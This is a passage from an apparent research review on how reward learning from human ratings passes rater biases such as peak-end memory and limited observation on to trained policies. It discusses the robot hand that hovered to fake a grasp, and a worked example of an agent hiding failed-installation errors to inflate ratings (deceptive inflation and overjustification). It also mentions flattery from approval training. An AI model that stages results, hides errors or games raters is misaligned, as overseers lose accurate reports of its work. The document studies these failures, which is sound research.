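Foster and Young also prove that a manager without skill can use this trick to copy any record of returns above a benchmark, with a probability of 1 divided by the factor by which the record beats the benchmark. A record that ends up twice as high as the benchmark can therefore be faked half the time. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that delaying bonuses or reclaiming them after losses doesn't remove the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

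A trained policy can end up in the same position as Oz without being cunning. If it happens to take a shortcut that usually works, training will reinforce the shortcut until the disaster happens. Waiting longer before rating the policy helps only if the disaster happens during the wait, but a rater who inspects how the robot works may notice the danger before it causes harm.

### Can training find such a policy?

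Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, which does not capture a peak. *To the Max* (2024) explains that when an agent maximises its highest reward instead, the best action depends on the highest reward so far as well as on the current state.

For example, suppose that at each of ten steps a robot can either work carefully, for a quality of 1, or try something flashy that yields 1.8 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. Under the peak-end score from earlier, careful work throughout scores 1.00 and flashy work throughout averages 1.17. The best plan is to try the flashy option until it succeeds once and then work carefully, which averages about 1.23. To follow this plan, the robot has to remember whether a flashy attempt has already succeeded.

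A score based on the peak and the ending is not a sum of rewards, but this is not much of an obstacle. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that standard methods can handle many such scores once the agent's state includes a summary of its past rewards. A language model that reads the whole conversation before each reply already has much of that history.

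A learning algorithm can favour peaks even when the reward does not. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) had a small neural network evaluate two paths. One gave 2 points at each of ten steps. The other gave 10 points at the third step, 6 at the last, and nothing at the rest. With later rewards discounted, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the peaked one 12.81, but under some settings of the algorithm the network valued the peaked path more. This happened because a single large reward changed the network's weights too much. Switching to RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large updates, removed the error. Such methods are standard in modern AI, so this is probably a minor cause of behaviour that favours peaks, but researchers who find such behaviour should rule it out before blaming the raters.

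### Low points on purpose

People who design concerts, holidays and other services have studied a similar problem because they want customers to remember the experience fondly. Unlike the ten-step model, their models assume that customers gradually forget earlier parts and get used to the quality they have been receiving, so an improvement feels better than steady quality.

Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, find that a short experience should build steadily towards its best part. A long one should start well, dip in the middle and rise steeply at the end. Most of a long experience should go to the activities with the lowest service level, because that makes the final rise steeper.

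Under this model, the best part never belongs in the middle, although real performers often put it there. Li, Dai and Qi (2021), in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, explain the difference by assuming that people forget the peak more slowly than everything else. The best place for the peak can then be the middle, in which case the designer should put a low point right before or after it. A low point before the peak makes the peak a pleasant surprise, while one after it lowers expectations for the rest. A designer choosing activities for a long programme may do best to include the most and least enjoyable ones and leave out those in between. *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services*, a review of such models, also finds that the best structure usually goes up and down, with breaks to create contrast, though a steady build-up is best in many extreme cases.

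These low points are a more serious problem for ratings than the neglected rooms in the ten-step model, where the agent neglects rooms only to save effort. With unlimited effort and a ceiling on quality, that agent would clean every room perfectly. With a contrast effect, doing a step badly can itself raise the score. Suppose the rater judges the peak by its quality plus a fraction k of the improvement over the step before. Each unit of quality in that earlier step then adds 0.04 to the score through the mean but subtracts 0.3k through the contrast. If k is more than about 0.13, the agent scores highest by doing the earlier step as badly as possible, even when doing it well takes no effort.

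It is an open question whether raters of robots respond this strongly to contrast. Service designers usually create contrasts to please customers, but sellers can also use them for their own benefit. In *High-Low Promotion Policies for Peak-End Demand Models*, Cohen-Hillel, Panchamgam and Perakis (2023) study shoppers whose demand depends on peak and recent prices. They prove that, under certain conditions, a shop earns the most by alternating between high prices and deep discounts. On data from large retailers, their method raised estimated revenue by an average of 5.1% to 15.6% over current practice.

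### An AI system designed around the peak-end rule

Some developers aim for the peak and the ending deliberately. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Alignment in Time*, built APEMO, a scheduler that decides how much computation a language model should spend on each turn of a long task. It leaves the model itself unchanged and chooses a schedule to maximise

αQ + βR − γF − λC

Here R measures how likely a user would be to use the system again, F is frustration and C is cost, and the Greek letters are weights. Q is the quality of the whole task:

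Q = w_p × (best turn) + w_e × (average of the last two turns)

The main experiments used small models with about one to two billion parameters, on tasks of two or eight turns. In the eight-turn tests, APEMO improved quality by 14% over another peak-end scheduler and cost 6% more to run. In the two-turn tests, it improved quality by 8% and cost 3% more. Adding it to a team of three agents that plan, carry out and criticise the work raised quality by 41% and cost by 7%.

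These gains are hard to interpret because the quality measure favours peaks and endings. Shi and DiFranzo call it "mean quality" in their tables, but the only formula they give for task quality is Q. With equal weights on the two parts of Q, the robot that neglected nine rooms would score 2.38, and the one that cleaned all the rooms evenly would score 1. Much worse work overall can therefore get a higher Q. In the two-turn tests, the "ending" is the entire task, so these tests can't show whether a better ending came at the expense of what preceded it.

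Some signs suggest that APEMO does not neglect the middle. Although the formula rewards the best turn, the scheduler looks for the worst turns and repairs them. When returns diminish, extra effort helps the worst turns most, so these repairs could well raise the plain average too. Average frustration, which the researchers estimated from signs such as repetition and drifting off topic, also fell slightly in the eight-turn tests. However, the drop relative to the other peak-end scheduler was not significant in their stricter test (p = 0.115).

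Shi and DiFranzo argue that people predictably give extra weight to peaks and endings when they evaluate things, and that a system serves its users better by taking this into account than by treating it as a bias to correct. This is plausible when the user's memory of the experience is part of the product. For a system that plans and carries out work, the argument shows only that users would like the result more. Someone who reuses the system because it finished well may rely on a plan with a serious mistake in the middle.

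No human users took part in the study, so it can't show whether APEMO helps users or exploits them. A fair test would give APEMO and an even scheduler the same amount of computation and ask users to rate the finished tasks. Experts would then check every turn without knowing which scheduler produced it. The case for APEMO would be strong if it scored higher on both the users' ratings and the experts' average, but if it scored higher only on the users' ratings, it would be exploiting the users. The researchers could also replace the best turn in Q with the worst one, which would reward the repairs the scheduler already makes and remove the incentive to polish a good turn.

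## When does a learned reward pass the rater's bias on to the policy?

Whether a learned reward passes on the rater's bias depends mainly on how much of an episode raters see at once and on whether the reward model has memory. In the previous section's ten-step model, the agent received the rater's score directly. RLHF usually puts a reward model between the rater and the agent, which can weaken the bias, pass it on, or turn it into an error that even the rater would object to.

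*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that the peak-end rule may lead raters to give more weight to the later and more intense parts of a clip, whereas an additive reward assumes that they weight all steps equally. Claims about how this affects the learned reward rest mostly on argument, because the available simulations of biased raters mainly test short clips.

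### Short clips and an additive reward

Suppose a developer cuts 50-step clips at random from 1,000-step episodes, and raters judge each clip mostly by its end. A step from the middle of an episode can appear in 50 clips, once at each position. It counts heavily when it ends the clip and hardly at all when it begins the clip. This is true of every step in the middle, so on average the ratings understate all of them by the same factor. Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, so the bias largely averages out. The last step of an episode is an exception because it can only appear at the end of a clip, but only one of the 951 possible clips contains it.

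Some of the bias can also reach the policy when quality changes gradually. Suppose the rater looks only at the last step, and quality rises or falls steadily within each clip. An additive reward can then match the ratings exactly by giving each step 1/50 of its current quality plus 0.49 of the change since the previous step. Over a 1,000-step episode, the changes add up to the difference in quality between the start and the end. Raising the quality of the last step by one point therefore adds about 0.5 to the total reward, while raising every step by one point adds about 20. The ending gets slightly more weight, but not enough to make it worth neglecting the rest.

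A bias towards peaks does not average out in this way, because a striking moment stands out wherever it falls in the clip. Suppose each clip has 50 steps and the rater scores it by its best step. Ordinary steps have a quality of 1, a few striking steps have a quality of 10, and no clip contains more than one striking step. To match the scores, an additive reward must be 0.02 for an ordinary step and 9.02 for a striking one. The striking step then gets 451 times the reward of an ordinary step, although it is only 10 times as good. Training on this reward would favour a striking step even if it ruined the next 20 steps. Later comparisons could correct part of the error, since a clip with two striking steps would score no higher than a clip with one.

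Developers also don't always choose clips at random. In *B-Pref*, a set of tests for this kind of training, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) mostly chose pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. The averaging still works if this selection doesn't favour particular positions in the clip. It would fail if, for example, the developer cut every clip to end with the robot completing something.

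### Whole episodes and an additive reward

When raters watch whole episodes, every clip ends where the episode ends, so their bias toward endings doesn't average out across clips. The learned reward can then be too high for any feature typical of good endings, and an additive reward includes that excess at every step where the feature appears.

Suppose the cleaning robot cleans for all ten steps in half of its training episodes. In the other half, it cleans for nine steps and then stands aside to show the room to the camera. The rater gives 0.1 points for each step of cleaning and 1 point for ending with a view of the room, so the two kinds of episode score 1.0 and 1.9. An additive reward matches both scores if it gives 0.1 for each step of cleaning and 1 for each step of standing aside. The policy that maximizes this reward stands aside for all ten steps and scores 10 without cleaning anything.

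The rater would give that episode only 1 point, so the policy fails even by the rater's biased standard. Showing the rater such episodes reveals the problem, but an additive reward that only distinguishes cleaning from standing aside can't solve it. The rater prefers nine steps of cleaning and one of standing aside to ten steps of cleaning, which requires a higher reward for standing aside than for cleaning. But the rater also prefers that mix to ten steps of standing aside, which requires the opposite. The developer could let the reward depend on how much time is left, or end the episode as soon as the robot stands aside, so that the robot can collect the point only once.

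Verma and Metcalf (2024) explain in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that many different rewards give the preferred episode a higher total, and that with too few comparisons the choice among them is arbitrary. A reward model can therefore get the totals right in its training data while crediting the wrong steps, and then fail on new behaviour. They give more credit to the steps that help a second network predict what happens next, assuming that people attend to such steps when judging. In simulations with unbiased labels, this method recovered 15% to 20% more of the true reward. But if raters attend to a few moments because of a bias, a method that successfully imitates their attention could pass the bias on more faithfully.

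An additive reward can also favour the ending when nothing in the scene marks it. Suppose the rater judges only how smoothly the robot moves in the last step. A reward that adds points for every improvement in smoothness and subtracts them for every decline sums to the final smoothness minus the initial smoothness. If all episodes start equally smooth, this matches the rater's judgments exactly. A policy can then move jerkily for most of the episode without lowering its total reward, as long as it ends smoothly. This requires the reward model's input to include changes in smoothness as well as its current level. The same reward is sensible for lasting results, such as the tidiness of a flat, because the final state includes the work of earlier steps.

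### Reward models with memory

A reward model that takes the whole episode into account can represent a rater's peak-end bias. Whether the bias passes to the policy depends on which part of the reward model the developer uses to train the policy.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that most work on RLHF assumes an additive reward, and list only a few exceptions. One of them comes from Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, who wanted to allow for people's sensitivity to remarkable moments. Their model scores a clip as

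w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

where H is the number of steps. The reward r_t depends on everything up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. For a rater who goes mostly by the ending, the model can give the last few steps large weights.

However, Kim and colleagues train the policy only on the rewards and discard the weights. If the weights capture all of the rater's bias, the policy gets a fairer reward than the rater's own judgments would provide. This separation is not guaranteed, because the ratings depend only on the products of weight and reward. A moment with a weight of 0.1 and a reward of 6 adds as much to the score as one with a weight of 0.3 and a reward of 2, so the rater's bias toward a striking moment could end up in its reward.

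The way Kim and colleagues compute rewards also helps keep a bias toward endings from reaching the policy. During policy training, they compute each step's reward by feeding the model that step and the ones just before it. Each step is therefore the last in its own clip, so any bonus for the last position goes to nearly all steps equally. This does not prevent a bias toward peaks, because a reward model with memory could reward each step only for the amount by which its quality exceeds the best so far. If quality starts at 0 and then goes 3, 5, 4, 9, the rewards are 3, 2, 0 and 4, which add up to the peak of 9.

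Kim and colleagues tested their model on comparisons made by real people. The table shows the resulting policies' scores on the actual tasks, averaged over the tasks in each group and eight runs of each task.

| Simulated tasks | Additive reward model | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
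| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The transformer's advantage is what we would expect if raters weigh some moments more than others, but memory could also help in other ways. The scores cover whole tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the policies neglected the middle of a task.

Training the policy directly on judgments of whole episodes removes the filter. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) sample several episodes from a policy, compare them in pairs, and reward each episode by the share of comparisons it wins. They prove that this method works for preferences that depend on an episode's history. If a rater consistently ranked episodes by their peak and ending, and the task involved no chance, the method would train the policy toward the lopsided one from the ten-step model.

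One of their simulations comes close to testing this. The simulated rater preferred as much reward as possible in the first three quarters of an episode, provided the reward in the last quarter stayed below a limit. The policy learned to satisfy this preference, which shows that a rater's different treatment of the last quarter can affect the policy. However, this rater capped the reward in the last quarter, whereas a peak-end rater would give the ending extra weight.

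### Simulated raters who favour the end

Lee and colleagues built simulated raters, or "teachers", with various human flaws. Their "myopic" teacher simulates a rater who remembers the end of a clip best. It multiplies the true reward at step t by 0.9^(H − t), where H is the number of steps in the clip, and prefers the clip with the higher total. In the 50-step clips used for their two walking tasks, the last step has a weight of 1 and the first about 0.006, and the last 10 steps carry 65% of the total weight. The last 10 steps carry 70% in the 25-step clips used for two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole.

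Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms with each teacher, ten times per task, and measured the policies' true reward, or their success rate for the robot arm. The results for the myopic teacher appear only in graphs. In the text, they single out two other teachers as harmful. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the other chooses with some randomness, so it often errs when the clips are close.

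Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, give exact figures for the myopic teacher with three algorithms, including their own, which tries to filter out wrong labels. Each cell of the table shows two averages over five runs, the first with an unbiased teacher and the second with the myopic one.

| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (total reward) | 877 → 763 | 914 → 882 | 959 → 952 |
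| Four-legged walking (total reward) | 620 → 623 | 683 → 526 | 678 → 688 |
| Pressing a button (% success) | 100 → 99.8 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Hammering (% success) | 37 → 48 | 67 → 42 | 56 → 71 |

Results with the myopic teacher were worse in six of the twelve comparisons, better in four and identical in two. Most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest drop, for RIME in two-legged walking, was less than 1%. Wrong labels did far more damage. When 30% of the labels were wrong, PEBBLE earned only 431 in two-legged walking and pressed the button successfully 22% of the time.

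The tasks may explain much of this. A robot that walks well for the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip has probably walked well for the previous 40 too, so the myopic teacher should disagree with the unbiased one on far fewer pairs of clips than the roughly 29% expected if the quality of each step varied independently. When they do disagree, the clips tend to be nearly equal in quality, whereas a random mistake can reverse the choice between a good clip and a terrible one.

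These simulations therefore fit the argument that a bias towards the end of short clips does little harm. They don't test whole episodes, where, by the same argument, the bias would do more harm, or tasks in which a robot can finish well after doing badly earlier. Simulated raters may also be a poor substitute for people. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one method did much worse with labels from a simulated teacher than with labels from people, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

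### Simulated people who go for the best moment

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated a bias towards peaks. Their simulated person steers an agent across a grid of coloured tiles, and a learner tries to work out from this how much reward each colour gives. The person has an "extremal" bias, which means valuing a path according to this rule:

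value now = max(r, (1 − α) × r + α × value of what follows)

Here r is the reward for the current step and α runs from 0 to 1. When moves have random results, the rule averages over them. The value of a path is its single best reward when α = 1 and only its immediate reward when α = 0. For a path with rewards of 1, 5 and 2, the value at the start is 5 with α = 1, 3 with α = 0.5, and 1 with α = 0.

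The learner's model doesn't include this bias. In the model, the person tends to choose better actions but sometimes errs at random, and a rationality parameter, β, sets how reliable the choices are. At β = 0, the choices are completely random, and a higher β makes the learner give each choice more weight. Ghosal and colleagues compared a learner with β fixed at 1, one that first estimated β from 20 demonstrations with known rewards, and one that was given the exact bias.

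Estimating β improved the results for the extremal bias, but the learner that knew the bias often still did much better. The exact figures reported are for a person with both the extremal bias (α = 0.5) and a strong preference for immediate rewards. Regret is scaled so that 0 means the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 means behaviour no better than random. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the estimated β, and 0.05 with full knowledge of the biases. In this example, the remaining gap of 0.06 is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

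A lower β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from the person's behaviour, but it doesn't capture the fact that the person was pursuing the best moment. It also doesn't help when many possible rewards fit the biased behaviour about equally well. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β did worse than full knowledge of the bias at the levels of extremal bias where this happened. They still recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available, because too high a β makes the learner draw confident conclusions from the person's mistakes.

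The simulation concerns people who demonstrate a task, so it doesn't directly show what happens when people with an extremal bias rate clips. Ghosal and colleagues also use "myopia" to mean planning too little for the future and giving the most weight to early rewards, while the myopic teacher in Lee and colleagues' *B-Pref* gives the most weight to recent ones. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated comparisons by people who weigh early rewards most, even the learner that knew the bias could recover the reward well only over a limited range of bias levels. This is probably because ratings contain little information about the parts of an episode that the rater ignores, and knowing about the bias doesn't restore it. The same reason applies to ending biases.

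### When the learner's model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of how people judge will be perfect, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model become large errors in the reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this, both for rewards learned from demonstrations.

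Hong and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a learner can infer a very inaccurate reward even from a person who behaves almost exactly as it assumes. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there could be such a person whose most likely choices are the observed actions, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. They prove this by constructing a person who departs from the learner's model only at the exact actions in the data, which a real person is unlikely to do.

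The encouraging result concerns the average over possible sets of demonstrations:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average difference between how the person acts and how the learner assumes they act, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Halving D halves the limit on the error. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as the reward for an option rises, a person who has started to favour it does not turn away from it again. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation task can violate this assumption.

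They also derive an upper limit on D for people who plan too little for the future, but it can be very loose. Suppose there are five actions, no reward is larger than 1, and the person discounts the next step's reward by 10% while the learner assumes 1%. The limit is then 900, which is far too high to guarantee anything useful.

Their experiments are more reassuring. In one, they trained a policy to imitate ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As they moved the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards this human-like policy, the error in the inferred reward shrank, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

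These results are about people who demonstrate a task, so peak-end raters would need their own analysis. A small error in the reward can cause a large loss once a policy optimises that reward. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward itself because some environments greatly amplify small differences in reward. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the reward model is off by δ per step on average, the estimated long-run value of a policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ) on average, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times δ. But δ is the average error in the situations this policy gets into, and training pushes the policy towards situations where the reward model overestimates the reward. An error measured before training may therefore be much smaller than the error after it.

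### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that trained a policy on ratings from people who demonstrably favoured peaks or endings, then measured how well the policy did in the middle of the episode. The closest studies each cover part of this. Swamy and colleagues trained a policy on preferences that treated the last quarter differently, but the preferences were simulated. Kim and colleagues used real people's comparisons, but measured only the overall result. Veselý and colleagues found a preference for peaks in a network's own value estimates, but no biased rater had caused it.

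Existing data could answer part of the question. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers differed from those given by an expert-written formula. Researchers could check whether, in those cases, the students tended to choose the clip with the better last second or the better single moment. They could also use the students' choices to estimate the discount in the myopic teacher's formula and see whether 0.9 is realistic. To learn how such a bias affects a policy, they would still have to train one on the ratings and score every part of its episodes separately.

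## Can agents learn to stage what the evaluator sees?

Agents have learned to do this at least once. In 2017, a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings learned to hover in front of an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The raters misjudged depth, and nothing suggests that they favoured peaks or endings. A later theorem describes how a policy can get high scores from raters who see only part of what happens. Much of it also applies to raters who see everything but neglect the middle.

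### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the method that Christiano and colleagues developed, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp items. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

A video from a single camera shows the direction of an object but not its distance. Suppose the object is 100 cm from the camera and the hand hovers between them, 10 cm from the object. The hand looks only about 11% larger than it would touching the object, which is easy to miss in a short clip.

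The reward model may have had enough information to distinguish a fake grasp from a real one. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, which did not include grasping, the reward model received data from the simulator while the raters saw only video. But if raters like a fake grasp as much as a real one, a reward model that scores the fake lower will predict their choices less accurately, so training will push the two scores closer together.

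Hovering was probably also easier to discover by trial and error. A real grasp requires the fingers to close around the object in the right place, whereas a fake one only requires the hand to be between the camera and the object. A real grasp can also slip, and the raters would see that.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Raters who can see the gap can choose real grasps over fake ones, and the reward model can then learn the difference from their choices.

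### What one incident can prove

The incident shows that training on real people's ratings can produce staging. It supports the third link of the argument, that optimisation finds behaviour raters reward by mistake, but is little evidence for or against the first, because someone who misjudges depth would do so at any point in the clip.

OpenAI's account also doesn't show how common staging is. It consists of two sentences and an animation, and doesn't give the number of training runs that produced the behaviour or the number of raters who fell for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds only that raters "sometimes believed" the hand was grasping the ball. The problem could have appeared in almost every run or in one run out of a hundred. The success of the white lines suggests that the cause was raters' difficulty judging depth, but OpenAI does not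 say whether the robot then learned to grasp properly.

Writers on AI safety have often repeated the story, which can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. DeepMind (2020), for example, describes the same incident, saying that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". The word "fool" suggests an intention that the robot did not need to have.

A proper experiment would be fairly easy because the simulator can record whether the fingers touch the object, which gives V without further inspection. Researchers could train twenty hands with the white lines and twenty without, then count how many in each group learn to hover.

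### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the policy has access to the full state of the world, but the rater doesn't.

An observation function determines what the rater sees in each state. For the grasping robot, the state includes the hand's position in three dimensions, but the observation is a flat image, so two different states can produce the same image.

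The rater also has a belief about what they could not see. This belief assigns a probability to each trajectory that might have produced the observations, and it doesn't have to be accurate. The observed score of a trajectory is the value the rater expects it to have:

observed score = sum over possible trajectories of (rater's probability × true value)

Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose between trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using observed scores in place of true values. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then trains the policy to maximise its average observed score. In the first section's notation, this average is S and the average true value is V.

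The rater overestimates a trajectory if its observed score is above its true value, and underestimates it if the score is below. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over everything a policy does, counting it as zero where it doesn't occur. They then define two kinds of failure by comparing the policy with the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the policy more than the best one, and its observed score is higher.
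- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the policy less than the best one, but its true value is lower.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with childhood chores in an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch is engaging in deceptive inflation. A child who takes every detour through the living room so that the parents see the broom is engaging in overjustification. The parents learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and the child keeps walking past the television.

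Emmons explains that the definitions deliberately leave out what the agent thinks or intends, so the hovering hand can count as deceptive inflation even if nothing in its network represents the rater.

### Why one of the two must appear

Lang and colleagues consider a policy that has the highest possible observed score but not the highest true value. They prove that it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if each state always produces the same observation and the truly best policy does not also have the highest observed score.

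The proof is short. For any trajectory, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals the observed score minus the true value. The same holds for a policy's averages:

average overestimate − average underestimate = S − V

Moving from the truly best policy to the one with the highest observed score raises S and lowers V, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow too, which requires the average overestimate to rise or the average underestimate to fall. A higher overestimate combined with the higher S is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimate combined with the lower V is overjustification.

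This argument applies to any two policies, optimal or not, where one has a higher S and a lower V than the other, which is how the first section defined exploitation. Every policy that exploits a rater of this kind therefore shows at least one of the two failures, even if its training is far from finished.

The theorem does not show how often exploitation happens or how much harm it does. Training may prevent some exploitation. Emmons points out that a reward model that scores individual states might assign high reward to the cleaning, which the parents value, and low reward to the detour, which they dislike. The policy could then clean without the detour, even though no rater had ever seen and approved of that behaviour.

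### A hidden error message

One of the paper's examples shows both failures. An AI agent has to install graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point.

The rater sees only a log. If the log shows that the drivers installed successfully and contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. The table shows each option's true value and observed score in two versions of the example.

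| After installing the drivers | CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%: true value | Observed score | CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%: true value | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first version, the best option is to install CUDA openly, but hiding errors gets the highest observed score. When the installation works, the rater sees the success and gives it the full 11 points. When it fails, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5, and so gives it the expected value of −2. The observed score averages 4.5. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, or 1.5 on average over all attempts.

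In the second version, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop. But the rater is so suspicious that stopping looks terrible. The agent gets the highest observed score by trying to install CUDA openly, which usually fails but proves that the agent is not hiding anything. The result is overjustification, as the rater's underestimate falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true value falls from 1 to −2.5.

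Hiding errors beats installing openly whenever suspicion is below 5/6 (about 83%). Lang and colleagues checked this threshold by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices, and the resulting policies switched between the two behaviors exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that real people judge this way.

The right level of suspicion also depends on what the policy does. If the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors, every log that doesn't mention CUDA means a hidden failure. A rater who realises this will become suspicious enough that hiding errors no longer raises the agent's ratings. But once the agent stops hiding errors, the suspicion is no longer justified. If it fades, hiding errors will raise ratings again. Filan raises this problem in the interview, and Emmons says the paper doesn't analyse how training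 would resolve it. Lang and colleagues show, however, that a perfectly rational rater who knew the exact policy would get its average value right, which would leave nothing to exploit.

Instructions can make raters less suspicious. For their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues told raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The rule makes ratings more consistent, but a rater who follows it strictly won't wonder what the camera missed.

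Sometimes no way of rating produces the right behavior. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example, adapted here to the cleaning robot. Suppose that cleaning properly and pushing clutter behind the sofa both produce the same tidy view, but a robot that cleans properly knocks over a lamp one time in twenty. If the rater prefers the tidy view, hiding the clutter earns the higher average score because it never knocks over the lamp. If the rater suspects hidden clutter and rates the tidy view below one with a fallen lamp, the robot will learn to knock over lamps.

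The theory also leaves out some of the harm because, as *RLHS* (2025) points out, it counts only what happens during the interaction. If the user later relies on the broken installation, the theory doesn't count the resulting loss.

### Are neglected moments like unseen ones?

A rater who watched the robot clean the first three rooms but then forgot them has to guess how clean they are, much like a rater who never saw them. Emmons says limited observation can also represent which factors a person considers at all, although the paper makes no precise claim about this.

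In the four-room example from the first section, the robot can bring every room to 6 out of 10, or leave three at 4 and bring the last to 9. A third plan is to bring every room to 5 and use the remaining time to show the rater all four again at the end. The table gives the scores from two raters who remember only the last room unless the robot shows them all four again. The trusting rater assumes the forgotten rooms are as clean as the last one, and the suspicious rater assumes they are at 3.

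| Plan | True total | Trusting rater | Suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms at 6 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Three rooms at 4, the last at 9 | 21 | 36 | 18 |
| Four rooms at 5, with a closing tour | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The trusting rater gives the highest score to the robot that neglects three rooms. This is deceptive inflation, even though the last room really is as clean as it looks. A robot can therefore mislead a forgetful rater by reallocating its effort, without staging anything. The suspicious rater gives the highest score to the tour, which is overjustification because the robot cleans less so that it can show the rater its work.

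The proof uses only the score and the true value, not the reason they differ, so it also works for a rater who remembers every room but gives the early ones little weight. In the ten-step model, the policy that put nearly everything into the last step had a score of 2.06 and a true value of 0.49, while even effort gave 1 for both. The overestimate rises from 0 to 1.57, which technically counts as deceptive inflation.

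But this rater doesn't believe anything false about any room, so "deceptive" is a poor description. The distinction between the two failures also becomes arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from every score doesn't change any comparison between policies, but the rater then underestimates even effort by 3 and the lopsided policy by only 1.43, so the same behaviour counts as overjustification. This problem doesn't arise for Lang and colleagues' rater, whose score estimates the true value and therefore has a fixed zero.

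The way to correct a rater's judgment also depends on what went wrong. A rater who missed something needs a better view, and one who forgot it needs a reminder. A rater who remembers the early rooms but discounts them might instead be helped by an instruction. For a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, Christiano and colleagues told raters that spending some time near the target and some time far away was worse than staying at a middle distance throughout. This discourages raters from judging by the best moment. An instruction like this would not have helped the raters of the grasping robot see depth.

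Peaks fit the theory less well than endings do. In Lang and colleagues' model, what the rater sees of a state depends only on that state. Whether a moment is the peak depends on all the other moments, so the observation function would have to depend on the whole trajectory. Forgetting can also be random, so the same rater may remember an event one day and not the next, but the theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

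The most important difference between neglected and unseen moments is that people can notice a neglected moment if it is bad enough. A robot can wreck a room that no camera covers without lowering its score, but if it smashes a window while the rater is watching, the accident may become the most memorable part of the video. Treating neglected moments as unseen therefore exaggerates how far their quality can fall. A robot trained by an inattentive rater has reason to do mediocre work in the early rooms, but also to avoid anything there that would catch the rater's attention.

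## Do language models trained on approval become better or only more convincing?

Language models trained on approval can become better or only more convincing, depending largely on whether the model can find the right answer and whether raters can recognise it. In one experiment, training on approval left models about as accurate as before but made their mistakes much harder to spot. In a partial replication, the model could read the whole text it was answering questions about, and its accuracy rose sharply instead. Training on the reactions of real users has produced flattery and, in one case, a chatbot that said goodbye too early.

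### Wrong answers that people accept

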